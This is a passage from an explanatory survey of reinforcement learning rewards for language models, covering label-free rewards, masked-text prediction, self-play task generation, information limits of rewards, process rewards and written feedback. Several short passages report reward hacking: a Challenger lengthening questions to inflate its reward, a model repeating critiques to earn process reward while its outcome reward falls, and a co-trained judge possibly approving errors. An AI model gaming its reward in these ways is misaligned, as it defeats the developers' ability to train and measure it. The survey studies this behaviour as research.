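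A different model can supply the confidence instead. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response for being probable under a frozen model $\pi_\phi$, usually from another family:

$$r(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

The main version uses a second model to score and compare rollouts token by token. If this second model has learned that 1 is not a prime, it should assign a low probability to a sentence that counts 1 as prime, even when most of the policy's own rollouts contain that sentence. The policy therefore can't raise this reward just by making its rollouts agree with each other.

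Gorbett and Shirazi tested the method on general instructions, not mathematics, with policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two AI judges preferred the trained models to their starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. In a test with one Qwen model, the win rate was 70.0% with the best outside scorer, 63.0% when the starting model scored the responses, and 55.8% with a randomly initialised scorer. The outside scorer therefore improved results beyond the general effect of training. The claim that the method matches preference training has weaker support, since the trained OLMo model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with a version trained by DPO.

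This reward trains the policy to behave more like the second model, much like distillation, and can correct only errors that the second model doesn't make. In the main experiments, the second model was larger and already trained to follow instructions, so the method needed no new labels but still relied on that earlier training. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they did not test long training, where He and colleagues found that other label-free rewards fail.

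## Can unlabelled text or self-made tasks supply the reward?

Ordinary text can correct a model's confident mistakes because somebody else wrote it, whereas rewards based on the model's own confidence or voting can't. A developer hides part of a passage, has the model predict it, and scores the prediction against the original wording. In another approach, the model writes its own problems, and a program or a vote scores the answers.

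### Hiding part of a text

Suppose a web page reads: "The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. So there are eight of them." Pretraining trains the model to predict each of its tokens directly. The methods in this section let the model reason before it predicts, and they reward reasoning that leads to a good prediction.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) hides the text after a chosen point, such as the "and" before 19, and has the model predict what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the hidden text and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Most tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so a small model first measures how uncertain the next token is at each position, and training skips the easy ones.

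Exact matching is strict because text often has several good continuations. In one of the paper's examples, the policy must continue "we can go over some" in a maths lesson, and its candidates are "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three are sensible, but at most one earns the reward.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, also hide the next token but reward its probability instead of a match. For a context $x_{<t}$, reasoning $c$ and true next token $x_t$, the reward is

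$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c) - \log \bar\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy that predicts without reasoning. If the copy gives 19 a probability of 0.5, reasoning that raises this to 0.9 earns 0.59, and reasoning that lowers it to 0.2 earns −0.92. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the error that pretraining minimises.

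The copy has no effect on the updates. Its prediction is the same for every rollout from one context, so it cancels when RLP subtracts the group's average reward, like the offset in RLPR. The two rewards above differ by 1.50 whatever the copy predicts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the copy's lag helps to prevent reward hacking, but it's hard to see how.

RLPT, from Li and colleagues, hides a whole sentence and trains the policy to predict it. In one version of the task the policy sees only the preceding text, and in the other it also sees the sentence after the gap. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the original, so "That makes eight primes" would match the second sentence of the example. At first the judge compared the prediction with one sentence, but the policy often predicted several. Li and colleagues got better results by showing the judge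 several sentences of the original text and accepting any prediction that matched their beginning.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | Next token | Next token | Next or missing sentence |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match | Gain in log-probability | 1 for the same meaning |
| Extra model | Small filter before training | Slow copy of the policy | Judge for every rollout |
| Rollouts per prediction | 8 | 16 | 8 |
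| Length limit in tokens | About 8,000 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Starting model | Already trained to reason | Pretrained only | Pretrained, then instruction-tuned |

All three methods need far more computation than ordinary pretraining. RLP can generate up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning to predict one token of text. RLPT can generate twice as many to predict a whole sentence, or about 3,300 per token of text if the sentence has 20 tokens. He and colleagues argue that rewards from text can grow with the supply of text, which is practically unlimited, but computing power will probably run out before text does. RPT's experiments used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, and RLP predicted only one randomly chosen token per document.

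### Does predicting tokens improve reasoning?

Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest positions in held-out competition text, its accuracy was 20.4% when it predicted the next token directly. After RPT, its accuracy was 23.8% when it reasoned before predicting. Its scores on ordinary questions also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA.

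They also tested RPT as preparation for RLVR, using 256 training questions and 200 test questions. RLVR improved the original model from 51.2% to 52.7% and the RPT model from 56.3% to 58.3%. The RPT model's lead therefore remained after RLVR, though the test is small. Ordinary next-token training on the same text reduced the score to 10.7%, and RLVR recovered only 2.3 points. This is a weak baseline because the training seems to have destroyed the model's tendency to reason at length.

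RLP's experiments are more informative because they begin with models that have had no reasoning training. These are average scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests:

| Extra training | Before further training | After imitation and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP also did better than ordinary pretraining when both used the same amount of computation. On one reasoning dataset, RLP scored 43.4% with 170 million tokens of text, while ordinary pretraining scored 38.0% with 6 billion. The gains hardly depended on the kind of text. Training on each of six collections, including academic papers, textbooks and web pages, gave average test scores between 41.4% and 43.4%, compared with 34.2% for the model without this training.

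A 12-billion-parameter model improved even more, from 42.8% to 61.3%, but most of this advantage disappeared after imitation and RLVR, when the model with RLP averaged 68.1% and the one without it 65.3%. On science questions, averaged over four sampled attempts, the model without RLP scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%. Much of the early gain therefore probably came from abilities that later training would have brought out anyway.

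Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When both methods read the same text, RLP scored 49.6% in mathematics and RPT scored 47.5%, even though RPT made many more predictions. When both made the same number of predictions, RLP scored 46.0% and RPT 36.7%. This supports rewarding probabilities over exact matches, although RPT's developers had chosen a stronger starting model because the method needs one that already has some reasoning ability.

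### RLPT's results

Li and colleagues' cold start, a round of supervised training on instruction data, teaches the pretrained model to follow the prediction prompt. The fair baseline for RLPT is the model after this step, as these accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Base show:

| Test | Pretrained | After cold start | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.6% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.0% | 59.7% | 64.8% |
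| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7% | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 32.3% | 34.3% |
| KOR-Bench | 3.7% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.0% | 51.7% | 52.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.3% | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5% | 21.9% | 27.2% |

On most of these tests the cold start contributed more than RLPT did, but RLPT improved every score. On AIME, RLPT nearly matched RLVR, which brought the cold-start model to 27.6% on the 2024 questions and 27.7% on the 2025 ones. Applying RLVR after RLPT gave 29.9% and 29.0%, which is 2.3 and 1.3 points higher than RLVR alone.

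Pass@8 rose too, from 49.8% to 53.5% on AIME 2024 and from 41.6% to 43.6% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that RLPT extends what the model can solve. Eight attempts are too few to establish that, since in Yue and colleagues' tests the original models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

### Does RLPT remove human annotation?

Li and colleagues say that RLPT needs no human annotation to build its reward. The definition at the start does not count pretraining text as annotation, so the claim holds for the Wikipedia articles, research papers and online conversations in RLPT's training data, even though people wrote them.

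The instruction data is a borderline case. A person or a model had to write its responses, and RLPT can't start without them. But they are used to train the policy before reinforcement learning begins and play no part in the reward, so they count as human labour in the pipeline as a whole, not as annotation for the reward.

RLPT's curated question-answer data for mathematics counts as annotation at the first level, where each example needs its own label. When the hidden sentence belongs to a solution, the judge compares the policy's prediction with an answer that someone prepared, much as a verifier compares a rollout with a reference. Li and colleagues took this data from a collection meant for the last phase of pretraining, but it still serves as labels here.

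The judge needs no new labels either, but it may have been trained on existing human judgements. If so, it belongs at the second level, like the open reward model in Rufus-Air. RLPT thus needs no new annotation for general text, but that claim is too strong for mathematics. The AIME scores reflect training that included curated answers, so they don't show what web text alone would achieve.

### Other rewards hidden in data

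A model can predict things about a text other than its continuation. He and colleagues describe DuPO and SEAL. DuPO rewards an output if the model can reconstruct the original input from it. In SEAL, a model writes questions and answers about a passage and earns a reward according to how much they help it later. Nemotron-CrossThink turns questions from the web into multiple-choice form so that a program can check the answers, which still count as labels.

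Self-made tasks can also use images. In *SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a program rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model has to say by how much. Training on this task raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average on MMBench, a test of questions about images, from 73.0% to 80.4%. Training it instead to say whether two altered pictures came from the same original lowered the score to 69.3%, although the answers were just as easy to check, so an accurate reward doesn't guarantee that a task trains the right skill.

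### Absolute Zero: problems with an executor

The other way to avoid collecting questions is to have a model write them. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and both learn from the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in both roles and a Python interpreter as the environment.

Every problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, the proposer might write a function that counts the primes below $n$, with the input 20. Python runs it and returns 8. There are three ways to turn this into a question:

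- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the 20 and has to predict the 8.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 8 and has to find an input that gives this output. Python runs the program on the solver's input, so 20, 21, 22 and 23 are all correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the solution on other inputs, so memorising the visible pairs doesn't help.

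The interpreter discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or return different results on two runs. The remaining problems always have a correct answer, even if the proposer made a mistake. If its prime-counting function wrongly includes 1, the function returns 9 for an input of 20, and 9 is the correct answer because the task is to work out what the program returns.

The proposer should write problems from which the solver can learn. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

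$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the solver attempts a problem eight times, the problem's reward is 0.875 for one correct answer, 0.5 for four, and zero for none. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still solve. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that even this was optional.

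Their best-known result comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming. Training only on problems about programs raised its average from 56.6% to 61.6% on code and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Two other models, trained from the same Coder model on 22,000 curated coding problems, gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

Absolute Zero's overall average was 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best competitor, a model trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, but the two had started from different models. When both started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8% and the competitor 48.6%, so the human-made problems were slightly better. Larger coder models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points and occasionally produced reasoning that concerned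 Zhao and colleagues enough that they recommended safety work.

### R-Zero: problems with a vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains each in turn. A Python interpreter can't check a question written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* uses a majority vote among the Solver's answers.

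The Challenger earns the most when the Solver succeeds half the time. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the formula as

$$r_{\text{challenge}} = 1 - 2\left|s-\tfrac12\right| - \text{a penalty for repeated questions}.$$

The Challenger earns 1 when the Solver succeeds on four of eight attempts, and 0.25 when it succeeds on one or seven. This suits GRPO, since evenly split groups almost always give a learning signal. But "success" means agreeing with the vote, so the Challenger earns the most for questions on which the Solver is divided and the vote is least trustworthy. A confusingly worded question can split the Solver's answers as evenly as a hard one, and so earn the same reward.

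R-Zero still improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 points in mathematics, from 42.6% to 49.1%. The *R-Zero* project page also gives an overall average for each round, which includes general reasoning tests:

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1% | 34.5% |
| Solver trained with an untrained Challenger | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
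| R-Zero, round 3 | 34.6% | 38.7% |

Nearly half of the improvement came from questions generated by an untrained Challenger. Training the Challenger added most of the rest in the first round, and progress had almost stopped by the third round.

### Execution or votes?

He et al. class Absolute Zero's reward as external and R-Zero's as intrinsic. They expect external rewards to scale better, because a compiler doesn't become less accurate as the model improves. R-Zero takes its labels from a majority vote over the Solver's own answers, so it inherits the problems of majority-vote training. The vote also produces a label for questions that have no answer.

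Votes can cover more subjects, however, and this shows in the results. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning:

| Method | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| SPICE | 0, but uses documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
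| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3% | 56.0% |

R-Zero scored about a point higher than Absolute Zero, which trained entirely on code. SPICE did better than both. Its Challenger writes questions from documents and takes the answers from the same documents, which combines unlabelled text with self-made tasks. The documents provide a check on the model and cover subjects that a Python program wouldn't. Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

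### When the tasks get worse

Self-made problems can be poor even when their answers are checked accurately. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy, the task generator and the evaluator may adapt to one another while performance on any independent measure stagnates or declines.

Yu and colleagues saw part of this happen in R-Zero. Within 50 training steps, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20. It then recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. Lengthening the questions raised the Challenger's reward without making them better. They also became harder to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

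Absolute Zero shows the proposer earlier problems and prompts it to write a different one, which should slow this narrowing. But Yu and colleagues list it with R-Zero among the methods that often level off quickly and sometimes get worse. The interpreter can check that a program runs, but not whether the model would learn anything new from the problem.

### What a little human data adds

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, gives the Challenger up to five human examples each time it writes a question, and sometimes none so that it can still explore. The Solver trains on both human and generated questions, but only on those it answers correctly about 30% to 70% of the time.

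The examples are a random 1% or 5% of the 232,000 web questions used to train General-Reasoner. With 5%, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.0 points higher than with R-Zero and slightly higher than with General-Reasoner. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored 3.6 points lower than with General-Reasoner, so whether 5% is enough depends on the model. Question length and variety stayed stable during training.

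These examples come with answers, so they count as labels, but their number no longer grows with the number of training questions. They also give developers some control over which subjects improve. When Yu and colleagues took examples from only one subject, performance usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped most widely. R-Few uses the examples both to guide the Challenger and to train the Solver, so the results don't show which use matters more.

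### Successors in 2026

Newer systems mostly keep the proposer and solver but change their tasks or tools. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model writes questions that need different numbers of search steps, and a search engine supplies the evidence. *Agent0* adds tools and multi-step problems. *LongZero* (2026) applies training without human data to reasoning over long documents.

Vision models usually need some images to start from. *MM-Zero* (2026) avoids this need by adding a third role, a Coder, which writes programs that draw the pictures the Proposer describes. The Solver then answers questions about those pictures.

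Another change is to the proposer's reward. Absolute Zero aims to reward problems for how much the solver would learn from them, but uses difficulty as a stand-in. CPMobius, another 2026 system that He and colleagues describe, rewards a "coach" for changes in the "player's" performance. If the performance test is sound, the coach should earn less reward for questions that are merely long or confusing.

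Open-ended tasks are harder because a code executor can't score an essay and independently written essays rarely match. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with the challenger and solver. A judge trained alongside the solver could learn to approve the solver's mistakes, so such systems need an evaluator that is not involved in training.

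## How much does each kind of reward tell the model?

The usual reward is a single number for a response that may be thousands of tokens long, whether the problem comes from an exam, a web page or the model itself. This limits how much the policy can learn from each response. The policy can learn more from a reward that distinguishes more levels of quality or scores parts of the response separately.

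### The limit for a right-or-wrong reward

In information theory, an outcome with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2 P$ bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, a correct rollout carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a wrong one $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A binary reward can carry at most 1 bit per rollout on average, reached when the policy's chance of answering correctly, $p$, is 1/2. On the primes question $p$ is 3/8, so a correct answer carries 1.42 bits and a wrong one 0.68, for an average of 0.95. On a question that the policy solves 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and each failure carries only 0.014, so the average is 0.08 bits.

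*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) limits the information from $k$ rollouts of one prompt to $k$ times the entropy of the reward. Eight rollouts can therefore carry up to 7.6 bits on the primes question and 0.65 bits on the 1% question. GRPO can't use all of that information. On the 1% question, all eight rollouts fail in about 92% of groups ($0.99^8$), and every advantage in those groups is zero.

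Supervised training shows the model a correct answer to imitate. If only one answer is correct, seeing it carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows as the question gets harder for the model:

| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of eight with no signal | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 8.1 |
| 37.5% | 0.95 | 1.42 | 2.4% | 8.2 |
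| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 | 43% | 14 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 | 92% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.97 | 99.2% | about 1,000 |

Above a 50% success rate the order reverses. At 90%, the reward carries 0.47 bits and the answer only 0.15.

### Do more levels help?

A labeller's choice between two responses carries at most one bit. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but together they carry at most 18.5 bits, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. Labellers also disagree, which lowers the information further. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they share the same underlying preference and each misreports it independently with equal probability, that probability is about 16%, and one comparison carries only 0.36 bits about the preference. A reward model trained on these comparisons can score millions of rollouts to many decimal places, but its scores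 contain no human judgement beyond what the comparisons supplied.

A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A rubric with four yes-or-no criteria can distinguish 16 results, or 4 bits, though different results can get the same score once the weights are added up. Probability rewards, such as VeriFree's, have many more possible values.

But entropy measures only how unpredictable a reward is. A reward set by a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy but carries no information about correctness. Suppose a faulty checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. On the 1% question, its reward has 0.32 bits of entropy, four times that of an accurate check. Only 0.03 of those bits concern correctness, less than half of what the accurate check provides.

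A reward can carry at most $H(p)$ bits about whether a final answer is right, because that is the total uncertainty about whether it is right. Additional bits help only if they concern something else that affects correctness, such as where the reasoning went wrong. A score for each step or a written correction can provide this information.

### Human labels for each step

Per-step rewards are also called process rewards. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. Labellers read solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30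 test questions.

The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps, or there may be no mistake. Identifying which of these eleven possibilities is true can provide up to 3.5 bits of information. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their current reward model rated highly. In a smaller simulation, labeling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling solutions picked at random.

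When the process reward model picked the best of many sampled solutions, it was right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On more than 200 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process model. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

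They did not use the process reward for reinforcement learning, so their results concern only choosing among solutions.

### Step values from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human step labels with a calculation. For each step $s_i$, a model continues the solution $N$ times, and a program compares the resulting answers $a_j$ with the stored answer $a^*$. The step's value is either hard or soft:

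$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Suppose a rollout has just listed 1 as a prime, and two of eight continuations still reach the correct answer of 8, one by correcting the mistake and the other by leaving out a real prime. The soft value is 0.25, but the hard value is 1, which marks the mistaken step as good.

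A reward model trained on hard values then scored each step during PPO training. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The experiment did not test checking the final answer directly, which takes less compute, so it doesn't show whether step values would beat ordinary RLVR.

The method needs a stored answer for every problem, and a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, eight for each step. On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard values were 86% accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell as they added more, because each extra continuation gives a flawed step another chance to reach the right answer and be marked correct. On difficult problems, a correct step can get a 0 because none of its continuations reach the right answer. If continuations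 from a correct first step succeed only 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of cases.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of step labels. One test, ProcessBench, asks for the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The other picks the best of eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
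|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best at locating errors and worst at picking among eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a continuation measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. That chance matters more when picking a solution, because a flawed solution with a right answer counts as a success. None of the three kinds of label beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

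On Omni-MATH, the hardest set of problems in ProcessBench, the model trained on continuations recognised only 54.4% of fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on a judge's labels. We would expect this if many correct steps had received a 0. Training only on the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the error's location used about 40% of the data and worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels.

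### Implicit step rewards

PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gets token rewards from outcome labels alone. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and scores each token by comparing it with a frozen reference:

$$r_\phi(o_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

After each batch, PRIME adds up the token rewards in every rollout and adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the total predicts whether the answer check marks the rollout correct. Tokens that tend to occur in correct rollouts gain positive rewards. With $\beta = 0.05$, if the reference model assigns the mistaken 1 a probability of 0.4 and $\pi_\phi$ assigns it 0.1, the token's reward is −0.07. A token's advantage combines its own reward, the rewards of later tokens and the outcome reward, after subtracting baselines.

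After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9% when trained on outcome rewards alone. It also reached the same training reward with about 40% as many samples. Keeping the reward model $\pi_\phi$ up to date was important, and starting it as a copy of the policy worked better than training a separate process reward model first.

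PRIME receives the same verdicts as ordinary RLVR, so it adds no outside information. Its advantage must come from combining many verdicts to estimate which tokens matter. Math-Shepherd gathers new evidence by checking the answer each continuation reaches, but this may not add much. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that extra Math-Shepherd labels did not improve the implicit reward model that PRIME builds on.

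### Process rewards in 2025 and 2026

Despite these results, Cui and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading reasoning models still relied mainly on outcome rewards. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in R1's development but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reasons: general reasoning doesn't divide into obvious steps, steps are hard to judge, and a learned step reward is prone to reward hacking and needs retraining.

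Rewarding each step gives the policy more to exploit. If each plausible step earns 0.9 and the rewards are summed, ten steps earn twice as much as five, even if the extra five are useless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that summing also amplifies errors in the reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned a process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones learned to repeat the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

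Recent research mostly tries to make step labels easier to produce or more reliable. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step, using labels derived from sampled continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps in proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned judge to check each step against a declared type, for example that a function returns a number. Such a check is hard to exploit, but it may accept a wrong number because it has the right type.

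### Learning per unit of compute

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when rollouts have thousands of tokens, a model learns about a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from supervised training. One of its mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, or one per rollout. Training a small add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters, which fits the estimate.

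By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which works out to at most about 50 bits per GPU-hour, or six to seven letters of plain text.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides information 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficiently than pretraining. By its figures, a pretraining token carries up to 16 bits early on and about 3 later. A 10,000-token rollout yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's million-token task yields at most a hundredth of that. The essay notes that these are upper limits, that partial credit could raise the limits for reinforcement learning, and that some information is more valuable than the rest. It concludes that reinforcement learning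 will probably build deep skill in the trained tasks but less breadth than pretraining.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains within ten updates even though it supplies few bits. It suggests this is because those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to it. Training the model to imitate its own successful rollouts supplies far more bits but usually works less well. The essay accepts that the shortage of bits is real, and that this is why reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

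Morris and colleagues tested how little a model needs to store by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. They argue that over many samples, features that affect the reward add up and the others cancel out, whereas a model imitating a solution must also learn its incidental wording.

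The experiment probably overstates the gain in reasoning. In another setup, the same model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so some of the 15 points may reflect better formatting. The supervised runs also trained the model to imitate solutions it had not written, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Bridgewater (2026) reports that RLVR with very few parameters often gives weaker results. Bridgewater therefore trained a full-size teacher, then used feedback on every token to compress what the teacher had learned into a few kilobytes.

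Counting bits explains why reinforcement learning struggles on tasks the model almost never solves, but it poorly predicts how much a score will improve. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits were enough to raise its AIME accuracy about fivefold.

### Questions that give no signal

Like DAPO, PRIME filters out questions that give no signal, keeping only those on which the policy's accuracy is in a middle range. In a test with outcome rewards alone, this filter made training much less erratic. Filtering saves the computation for updates but not for sampling. At a 1% success rate, finding one group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers takes about 104 rollouts on average. PRIME's estimate of difficulty is also rough because it samples only four rollouts per question. A question that the policy solves half the time gives four identical rewards one time in eight.

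Sampling larger groups of rollouts helps only slowly, since a model with a 1% success rate needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. Raising the success rate first is often better, either by starting with easier questions or by training on text that resembles the target task. For code, PRIME rewards the share of tests passed, which can distinguish between programs that each fail at least one test.

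Filtering by difficulty also removes the questions with no correct rollout. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions may matter most for learning new abilities. A process reward could use them, because it can rank eight wrong rollouts by how far each got before its first mistake. PRIME doesn't use them because it filters questions before it computes the token rewards.

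## Can a model learn from written feedback instead of a score?

On the primes question, a rollout that ends in 9 and one that ends in 7 both get a reward of 0. A person marking them would write "1 is not a prime" on the first and "you left one out" on the second. These comments identify each mistake, but the policy gradient needs a number to multiply by, so researchers have had to find other ways to train on written feedback.

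### Revising one answer, or changing the model

The easiest way to use written feedback is to put it in the prompt and have the model try again. Two systems from 2023 made this popular. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for its next attempt. Reflexion's developers called this "verbal reinforcement learning", but neither system changes the model's weights. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that only the context changes, and a context has a limited length. Once a comment such as "1 is not a prime" is no longer in the prompt, the model is as likely as before to include 1 when asked for the primes below 50.

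Most users ask once and want a good answer, so feedback during training has to improve what the model writes without feedback. Training on exchanges that include feedback doesn't achieve this by itself. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to exchanges in which the policy answered, received a critique and answered again. On two of three logic puzzles, the policy's first answers were no better than after ordinary GRPO.

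### Asking for the response that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, treat a comment as a description of the response. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, starts with ordinary supervised learning. A reference model answers many prompts, and a reviewer comments on the answers. The researchers put each comment in front of its prompt and train the model to write the response that received it. The model learns to write a solution that counts 1 as a prime when given "1 is not a prime", and a good solution when given "correct and clear". At test time, the researchers put praise of this kind in front of each prompt to elicit good solutions.

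For a prompt $q$, a response $o$ and a comment $c$, the training target follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(o\mid q,c)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\;p_{\mathrm{env}}(c\mid q,o)}{\sum_{o'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o'\mid q)\;p_{\mathrm{env}}(c\mid q,o')}$$

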